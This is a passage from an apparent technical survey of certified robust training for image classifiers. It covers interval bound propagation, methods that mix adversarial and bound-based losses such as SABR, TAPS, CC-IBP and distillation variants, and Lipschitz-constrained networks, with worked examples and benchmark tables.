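Such schedules could be very long. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, cite a CIFAR-10 run that needed 900 of its 2,000 epochs to reach the full radius. They traced part of the problem to the initial weights. If each neuron has $n$ inputs, an affine layer multiplies the average interval width by $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$, where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average absolute weight, and the ReLU then halves it on average. Each layer thus changes the width by a factor of

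$$\tfrac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

Under Xavier initialization, a standard scheme for ordinary training, this factor is $\sqrt n/4$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$. The average absolute weight is then $2/n$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. A ReLU that is off over the whole perturbation set always outputs zero, so its interval has no width and doesn't loosen later bounds. Switching neurons off can therefore lower the loss, but a network with many inactive neurons has less capacity to classify. They added batch normalization to every layer, which shifts the ReLUs' input intervals back towards zero. During ramp-up, they also penalized growing intervals and an imbalance between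 active and inactive neurons.

With these changes, training took 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet, and required 20 to 60 times less computation in total than earlier methods. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, note that this method omitted the gradual changes in κ and β. Kaulen and colleagues find that all state-of-the-art methods use the regularization, but they return to tuning κ and β, along with the ramp-up length and the training radius.

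### Why looser bounds often train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter bounds give better networks, as one would expect. Using a radius of 0.3, they trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and certified each version with the relaxation used to train it. To score tightness, they certified one ordinarily trained network with each relaxation over a range of radii and measured the area under the resulting curve, so higher scores mean tighter bounds.

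| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear relations elsewhere. Across six combinations of data set and network, IBP came first in five and was 0.7 points behind CROWN-IBP in the sixth. However, the CROWN-IBP row omits the method's usual shift to IBP during training, and with that shift CROWN-IBP often beats IBP.

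The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in training. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any network it certifies every example that IBP certifies. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best for IBP, but gradient descent did not find it.

One of the two obstacles Jovanović and colleagues identify is that some relaxations have a discontinuous loss, which jumps as the weights change. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and $w$ is a trainable weight. For $w$ between −1 and 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU's output $z$ from below by $z\ge0$ and finds the correct minimum of 1. Just above $w=0$, it switches to $z\ge x+w$, and the computed minimum drops to almost 0. The gradient is zero just below the jump, so it doesn't reflect the drop. A large network has many such jumps under CROWN but none under IBP or DeepZ.

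The other obstacle is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bounds change in linear pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each layer makes this dependence more complicated. In the worst case, for three affine layers with ReLUs between them and 100 neurons per layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Plots from real networks show that DeepZ's loss bends sharply and can trap gradient descent at poor solutions.

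IBP is the only one of the five with both good properties, so the table cannot show how much each property matters. In a separate experiment that isolates continuity better, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening the intervals before each ReLU, in one version by a constant amount and in others by smaller amounts that jump as the bounds change. At one setting, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. A tighter version with few jumps reached 78.3%, but one with very many jumps fell to 11.3%, no better than guessing. Tightness therefore helps until the jumps become too frequent. Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations usually improved one property but worsened another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

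### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sharp bends cause the trouble, averaging them out should let tight bounds succeed. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average under Gaussian noise on the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[L(\theta+\xi)\bigr].$$

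In the example with a jump at $w=0$, the average mixes values from both sides, so the jump becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow. The noise is added to the weights and only during training, whereas randomized smoothing adds noise to the input.

Two algorithms, PGPE and RGS, implement this idea. PGPE estimates the direction of improvement from loss values alone, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. RGS uses gradients and is much more efficient. With tight relaxations, these methods outperformed the best existing methods on the same network architecture in many settings. This supports the view that tighter relaxations had underperformed because of optimization difficulties, not because of tightness itself.

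### How a network adapts to its bounds

Training a network with IBP makes it easy to certify with intervals in particular. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and found that IBP certified 89.3% of the test images, CROWN 34.7% and Wong and Kolter's relaxation 2.2%. Methods described as tighter can certify fewer images because their bounds aren't tighter everywhere. For an unstable ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, Wong and Kolter's linear lower bound falls to −0.5, while the interval lower bound is 0.

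Interval bounds can come close to the exact answer on a network trained with them. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with an exact solver on their CIFAR-10 networks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of the images and the solver certified 32.04%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this adaptation by propagation tightness, τ. This is the half-width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs, divided by the half-width of the box that IBP computes, so τ is 1 when the IBP box is as small as possible. In the worked example, the true margin ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and the IBP interval from −0.1 to 0.7, so τ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

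For a network of purely linear layers, the two half-widths are

$$\bigl|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\bigr|\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W^{(L)}|\cdots|W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon.$$

The first expression lets positive and negative contributions cancel before taking absolute values, while the second doesn't. With two layers, they agree only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. They differ in the worked example because $x_2$ lowers the margin through one hidden unit and raises it through the other.

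This rule leaves the network little freedom. If two layers combine into a 100 × 100 matrix with no zero entries, the designer can choose at most 199 of its 10,000 signs freely. Random weights are far from satisfying the rule. Mao and colleagues prove that expected tightness τ at initialization falls with the square root of the width, to 0.056 for two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons, and falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights, as Shi and colleagues do, stops the intervals from growing but leaves τ unchanged. Mao and colleagues also prove, under technical conditions on the gradients, that IBP training raises τ in deep linear networks. They formalized the proofs in the proof checker Lean.

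Their experiments confirm the pattern for ReLU networks. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP training gave a τ of 0.977 and clean accuracy of 42.2%, while adversarial training with PGD gave a τ of 0.007 and clean accuracy of 69.3%. The restrictions that make intervals tight seem to account for much of the lost accuracy.

A high τ isn't always necessary for high certified accuracy. At 2/255, the IBP-trained network had a τ of 0.803 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%. COLT, which runs attacks inside convex relaxations and uses no interval bounds, had a τ of only 0.009 but a certified accuracy of 60.7%, because its verifier was stronger. SABR and MTL-IBP take advantage of this by using interval bounds more sparingly during training.

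The theory also explains why certified networks tend to be wide and not very deep. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval-certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, while widening the network kept raising it by smaller and smaller amounts. Wider networks also had higher certified accuracy on test images in ten of eleven comparisons. The exception was plain IBP at 8/255, where the wider network's certified accuracy was 0.2 points lower.

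### What interval-certified networks can represent

The low accuracy of IBP-trained networks might come from the training or from a basic limit on what intervals can certify. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that there is no such limit if the network can be any size. For every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function closely enough that IBP is within δ of the tightest possible output interval for every input box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a network.

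Exact intervals are harder to obtain than close ones. The function $|x|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x$ between −0.6 and 0.6, IBP bounds each term separately by 0.6, so its upper limit for the sum is 1.2, twice the true maximum. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that rewriting the network cannot fully remove this looseness. If several inputs have the same output value, then some box strictly inside the smallest box containing them has an IBP interval that includes that value, even if no input in the inner box produces it. For $|x|$, both −1 and 1 give the value 1, and the IBP interval for the smaller box from −0.6 to 0.6 still contains 1.

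*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that relaxations tighter than IBP can give exact bounds on networks for more functions of a single input, and sometimes on exponentially more networks for the same function. With several inputs, however, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds on any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions, which are convex, piecewise linear and never decrease as an input rises. Since the approximation theorem still holds, these results concern exactness and do not limit certified accuracy.

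### When IBP training provably succeeds

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which training finds an interval-certified network. The result covers a two-class problem and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Training starts from random weights, changes only the first layer and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs must be suitably scaled, and no two training examples may become parallel vectors under any allowed perturbation.

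If the network is wide enough and the radius small enough, training with the IBP loss leads to zero certified error on the training set with high probability. IBP then certifies every training example, so its bounds agree with the network's true robustness on those examples. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new examples.

The proof holds only for very small radii. With $d$ input values and $n$ training examples, the largest permitted radius shrinks in proportion to $1/(d^{2.5}n^3)$, other things being equal. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, the denominator is about $6.5\times10^{22}$, so the guaranteed radius is many orders of magnitude below 2/255. In ordinary convergence theory, making the network wide enough usually guarantees convergence, but here the proof gives no guarantee above the permitted radius at any width. Wang and colleagues think this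 may reflect a limitation of IBP training itself.

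## Why do the best methods combine attacks with interval bounds?

Interval training penalizes a network for outputs that no input can produce. In the two-unit example of the previous section, an attacker can lower the margin from 0.3 to 0.1, but IBP's lower limit is −0.1, so only half of the drop is real. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, split such a limit into the margin at the centre of the box minus the half-width of the margin's interval, here 0.3 − 0.4. Training can raise the central margin or reduce the half-width, but these aims tend to conflict, because narrow intervals require the network to ignore fine detail in the image, and some of that detail helps to tell the classes apart. When IBP exaggerates the half-width, training makes the network ignore too much of this detail, which researchers call over-regularization. Depth makes the problem worse, since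 most linear and convolutional layers in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured widen the intervals 10 to 100 times.

Adversarial training keeps networks accurate, but verifiers can prove little about them. Training with interval bounds makes networks easier to verify but less accurate. The best methods use a loss between the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss.

### Why the loss need not be a bound

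A certificate comes from running a verifier on the trained network. If the verifier is sound, its proofs hold however the network was trained. A training loss that sometimes falls below the true worst-case loss may therefore reduce the number of images the verifier can prove robust, but it cannot lead to a false certificate.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, call a training method sound if its loss is always an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and unsound if it gives up that property for a closer estimate. They credit stronger verifiers with making unsound training practical. The drawback is that verification is slow. De Palma trained a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 with CC-IBP, one of the unsound methods described below, in 4.4 hours, and estimated that verifying it on the test set would take almost 20 hours.

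COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) was an early method of this type. It trains the network in stages. Each stage freezes the first layers, encloses all their possible outputs in a convex relaxation, and trains the remaining layers against attacks inside that relaxation.

IBP-R (2022) attacks the input itself, over a larger region than the target perturbation set, and penalizes unstable ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU with input bounds $l$ and $u$, the penalty is proportional to $u\,|l|$, which is twice the area of the triangle in its linear relaxation. In the two-unit example with the radius doubled to 0.2, the first unit's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so $u\,|l|$ is 0.12. The second unit is stable and adds nothing to the penalty. COLT and IBP-R improved on interval training at small radii but did worse at large ones.

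### Small boxes around an attack

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, computes intervals over only part of the perturbation set, chosen by an attack. Write $B(x,r)$ for the box of inputs whose values differ from those of $x$ by at most $r$, and $\underline m_j(B)$ for IBP's lower limit on $f_y-f_j$ over a box $B$. SABR runs PGD to find $x_{\text{adv}}$, moves this point inwards just far enough that a box of half-width $\lambda\varepsilon$ around it fits inside the perturbation set, and applies the interval loss to that box:

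$$x_\lambda=\Pi_{B(x,(1-\lambda)\varepsilon)}(x_{\text{adv}}),\qquad L_{\text{SABR}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j(B(x_\lambda,\lambda\varepsilon))}\Bigr).$$

With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP.

In the two-unit example, the attack lowers $x_1$ from 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves $x_2$ at 0.4, because $x_2$ has no effect on the margin. For λ = 0.5, the small box is centred at (0.55, 0.4) with a half-width of 0.05. The first hidden unit then lies between 0.05 and 0.25 and the second between 0.35 and 0.55, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.05 + 0.35 − 0.4 = 0. The small box gives a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.744 for the full box and a true worst-case loss of 0.644.

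The small box always contains the point the attack found, so the SABR loss is never below the adversarial loss. It can still fall below the true worst-case loss if the attack fails. If the attack had ended at $x_1=0.7$, the limit would have been 0.2 and the loss 0.598.

Shrinking the input box often narrows the output bounds more than proportionally. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −3 to 1, so its output ranges from 0 to 1. Halving the input interval around the same centre gives −2 to 0, and the output is then always zero. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input width when the centres of its input intervals tend to be negative. Their trained networks had more inactive than active ReLUs, which suggests that the centres usually do tend to be negative.

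### Intervals first, attacks second

TAPS, introduced by Mao and colleagues, divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP encloses the outputs of the first part in a box $Z$, and an attack then searches $Z$ for values that make the second part, $g$, go wrong:

$$L_{\text{TAPS}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\bigl(-\min_{z\in Z}\,[\,g_y(z)-g_j(z)\,]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The intervals make the loss too high, and the attack, which may miss the true minimum, makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel. This helps only if the second part of the network has several layers. If the two-unit network is split after its hidden units, the attack finds the corner of $Z$ where those units equal 0 and 0.3. The margin there is −0.1, the same as IBP's limit.

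TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassified point. Suppose the true class's score minus the scores of two wrong classes is 0.2 and 0.2 at one point in $Z$, and −0.1 and 3 at another. The first point has the higher loss, 0.97 against 0.77, but only the second is misclassified. Separate attacks find the smallest difference for each class, −0.1 and 0.2, but they slow training when there are many classes.

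Training also requires working out how the attack's result would change if the edges of $Z$ moved. Ordinary calculus gives no useful answer when the attack ends inside the box, so Mao and colleagues assign a gradient by rule. In each coordinate, a point on the lower edge passes its full gradient to that edge, and this share falls steadily to zero as the point moves to the middle of the box. The upper edge works the same way. With this rule, both parts of the network can be trained together, without COLT's stages.

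On a small network, SABR's loss estimated the worst-case loss with about a sixth of IBP's average error, and TAPS had about a fifth of SABR's error. A variant called STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small box.

### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues proposed that a good loss needs an adjustable position between the adversarial and interval losses more than it needs a clever construction. They call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it meets three conditions:

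- $L_\alpha$ lies between the adversarial loss and the bound-based loss for every α from 0 to 1.
- It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.
- It equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the bound-based loss at α = 1.

SABR qualifies, with λ as its α. To test whether anything more elaborate was necessary, De Palma and colleagues built very simple expressive losses. CC-IBP averages the score differences and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes the two losses and then averages them:

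$$L_{\text{CC}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-[(1-\alpha)\,m_j(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline m_j]}\Bigr),\qquad L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

$m_j(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the score difference at the attack point, and $\underline m_j$ is IBP's lower bound on that difference over the full perturbation set. In the two-unit example these are 0.1 and −0.1. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins to 0, which gives a loss of 0.693. MTL-IBP instead averages their losses, 0.644 and 0.744, to get 0.694. CC-IBP and SABR agree at every weight in this example because neither ReLU changes state, but they generally differ in larger networks.

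MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's at the same α, and the gap can be large when the interval bounds are loose. For example, if the margin under attack is 1 but IBP's lower bound on the margin is −100, then α = 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.70 for CC-IBP and 1.31 for MTL-IBP. This helps explain why MTL-IBP's clean accuracy drops faster as α rises, and why it needs a smaller α on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

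De Palma and colleagues compared these losses with the best published results for earlier methods. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06% / 56.18% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.70% / 27.50% |
| IBP-R | 80.46% / 62.03% | 52.74% / 27.55% |
| SABR | 79.89% / 63.28% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
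| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |

Combining attacks with intervals helps most at the smaller radius, 2/255, where CC-IBP beats IBP by 12 points in clean accuracy and more than seven in certified accuracy. At 8/255, almost all the benefit is in clean accuracy. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP perform so similarly that the exact formula seems to matter little, while the adjustable weight matters more. AdvIBP, a 2021 method that combined the same two losses through a specialized optimizer instead of a tuned weight, reached only 48.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, though it also lacked the newer initialization and regularization.

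De Palma and colleagues then tested the assumption behind SABR and TAPS that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss trains a better network. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of weights and estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. The network with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss was often not the one with the most accurate training loss. Losses that overestimated the worst case did better at 2/255, and losses that underestimated it did better at 8/255. The finding at 2/255 is firmer because branch and bound gives an upper bound when stopped early. A training loss above that bound is certainly too high, but one below it might still be correct.

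### Finding the right weight

As the weight on the interval loss falls from 1, certified accuracy usually rises and then drops. At high weights the network misclassifies too many images, and a misclassified image can't count as certified. At very low weights the network classifies more images correctly and resists more attacks, but the verifier can no longer prove its robustness. Results for TinyImageNet at 1/255 show both effects.

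| Weight on interval bounds | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (IBP) | 25.40% | 19.92% |
| 0.01 (CC-IBP) | 38.61% | 26.39% |
| 0.003 (CC-IBP) | 41.28% | 26.53% |
| 0 (adversarial training) | 47.18% | 17.4% |

The rows come from different training set-ups, and the last certified figure covers only the first 500 test images. Those images seem to be easier than average, so the drop on the full test set is probably larger. Melis and colleagues varied the weight within one set-up, testing eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005 with their own method, AD-CERT. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

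The best weight depends on the verifier and the radius. A less precise verifier needs a network with tighter intervals, so it needs a higher weight. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that the best weight for CC-IBP was near 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 but near 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, use distillation: they train a certifiable student to imitate an adversarially trained teacher.

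De Palma's CC-Dist matches the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. For each feature $i$, let $t_i$ be the teacher's value on the unaltered image. The student's value under attack is $h_i(x_{\text{adv}})$, and IBP bounds it between $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$. CC-Dist mixes these with the same α as CC-IBP, which gives a narrower interval from $a_i=(1-\alpha)h_i(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\underline h_i$ to $b_i=(1-\alpha)h_i(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\overline h_i$, and penalizes the end farther from the teacher:

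$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}}=L_{\text{CC}}+\beta\sum_i\max\bigl\{(a_i-t_i)^2,\,(b_i-t_i)^2\bigr\}.$$

Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8 and the IBP interval runs from 0 to 2. A weight of 0.01 then gives an interval from 0.792 to 0.812 and a penalty of about 0.043. At low weights the student mostly learns to match the teacher on attacked images, while high weights also require its intervals to be narrow.

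De Palma trained networks six times with the penalty and six times without it. The table gives averages and 95% confidence intervals. ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet data set with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data set and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
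| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |

The intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255, so the other gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The teacher must be robust. In a single run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one cut certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher.

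AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches the teacher's output probabilities and keeps the intervals out of the distillation:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

$P_t(x)$ contains the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ the student's on the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Apart from a constant, this term is the adversarial loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap between scores. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the student's scores for them should differ by $\log 18$, or about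 2.9. AD-CERT isn't strictly expressive, because at α = 0 its loss is no longer the adversarial loss.

### Two sets of figures for CC-Dist

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist themselves, with the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier as AD-CERT. The table compares their results with the figures De Palma reported from single runs. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

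| Data set and radius | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

In the controlled comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is between one and more than five points higher than CC-Dist's. But on two of the three benchmarks, CC-Dist's certified accuracy was much higher when De Palma trained the networks than when Melis and colleagues did. On those two benchmarks, both sets of networks have similar clean accuracy, and their accuracies under AutoAttack are within a point of each other. The networks that Melis and colleagues trained therefore seem about as robust as De Palma's, but harder to prove robust.

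Melis and colleagues note that the interval weight and the penalty on large weights match De Palma's, and they suspect that the choice of teacher caused the discrepancy. De Palma had tried several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student. Melis and colleagues tested four teachers, but only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the discrepancy was smallest. CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, and it trailed AD-CERT with every teacher. These results can't account for gaps of more than four points on the other benchmarks.

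Other differences may have contributed, and no experiment separates the possible causes. Melis and colleagues gave CC-Dist the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they averaged the network's weights over the course of training. On TinyImageNet they also changed the stride of one layer. For verification, De Palma used the OVAL framework with up to 600 seconds per image, while Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 seconds, of which branch and bound could take 400.

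In De Palma's own test, matching the teacher's outputs instead of its features gave 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, about one percentage point less than CC-Dist. However, this test applied the matching to CC-IBP's mixture of attacked scores and interval bounds, which AD-CERT avoids, so it doesn't show that AD-CERT is worse.

AD-CERT's advantage over CC-Dist is best supported on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues trained each method three times and found average certified accuracies of 35.78% for AD-CERT and 34.68% for CC-Dist. Elsewhere the choice looks more like a trade-off. When each method uses its own authors' settings, AD-CERT certifies 65.08% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. This is only 0.5 and 0.3 points more than CC-Dist, whose clean accuracy is 2.3 and 3.7 points higher.

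## How can a network's architecture limit its sensitivity?

Branch and bound may need many minutes to certify a single image. A Lipschitz network certifies a prediction in the same forward pass that produces it, because its design already limits how fast the scores can change. A function $h$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs.

### From margin to radius

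Suppose the margin at $x$ is $m$ and the margin function is $K$-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker who moves the input by less than $m/K$ lowers the margin by less than $m$, so the margin stays positive and the prediction does not change. The certified radius is therefore $m/K$.

A large margin guarantees little robustness if $K$ is also large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so $K$ must be at least about 145. A Lipschitz-bounded network guarantees that its prediction stays the same within a distance of about 0.24 from that image.

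With several classes, each score difference has its own constant $K_j$, and the smallest ratio counts:

$$r=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{K_j}.$$

Designers often bound the sensitivity of the whole score vector instead. If that vector is $L$-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, one unit of input change moves it by at most $L$. The attacker does best to lower one score and raise another by $L/\sqrt2$ each, so the certified radius is $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. In the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full $L$, so the radius is $m/(2L)$.

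### Why products of layer constants are loose

The easiest bound to compute on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has constant 1. An affine layer's ℓ2 constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

In the two-unit example used for interval bounds, the first layer turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1-x_2,\;x_1+x_2-0.5)$, and the last layer adds the two units. Both layers have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2 and the margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.15. This radius is exact, since lowering $x_1$ from 0.6 to 0.45 brings the margin, $2x_1-0.9$, to zero. The product is tight because the first layer is a scaled orthogonal matrix. It stretches every vector by $\sqrt2$, including the input change that it maps to the direction the last layer is most sensitive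 to.

Most matrices stretch some directions more than others. If one layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, and the next halves $x_1$ and doubles $x_2$, together they leave the input unchanged. Their true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but the product of their norms is 4. Ten such pairs in a row also leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms exceeds a million.

### Training with an option to abstain

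One remedy is to leave the weights free but train the network against its own product bound. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class, ⊥, which means "cannot certify this input". If $j$ is the predicted class and $K_{ij}$ bounds the constant of $f_j-f_i$, the score of the extra class is

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\bigl\{f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ij}\bigr\}.$$

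This is the highest score a rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after a change of size ε. If $f_j$ is still higher, the prediction is robust. In the two-unit example, the score of ⊥ is 2ε above that of the losing class. At ε = 0.1 this gap is 0.2, which is less than the margin of 0.3, so the network predicts a class. At ε = 0.2 the gap is 0.4, which exceeds the margin, so the network abstains.

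Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with ⊥ never the correct label, so the network is penalized for any steepness that stops it from certifying a correct answer. Such a network, called a GloRo net, also has a global property. When run at radius ε/2, it cannot assign different classes to any two inputs within ε of each other, because both certificates would cover their midpoint. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) extends the construction to certify that the set of $k$ highest-scoring classes cannot change.

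To see how loose the product bound was after training, Leino and colleagues searched for inputs where the scores changed as fast as possible, which gives a lower limit on the true constant. This limit reached 83% of the product bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet. Replacing the bound with this lower limit would have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%, so a perfect global bound could have added at most six points for that network. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 42 minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

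A global constant must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, even if that slope occurs far from any real image. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier can certify the same points with its global constant. Points with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart, so one can build a classifier whose score is the distance to a boundary midway between them. This score has the same slope everywhere, so the global constant is enough. Mangal and colleagues build on such results to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory, provided that differently labelled data are well separated. Neither group shows that training will find such a classifier.

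The certificate also depends on computing the spectral norms correctly. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one case, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded on more images than that figure allows.

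### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$ and leaves the length of every vector unchanged. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound stays at exactly 1 however many such layers the network has. Early methods added a penalty on $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert^2$, which brings the weights close to orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Most later methods train free parameters $\theta$ and pass them through a formula that always gives a valid layer. In the table, $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of $\theta^\top\theta$.

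| Layer | Formula | Effect on lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | Preserves them |
| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots$ | Preserves them if the series is complete |
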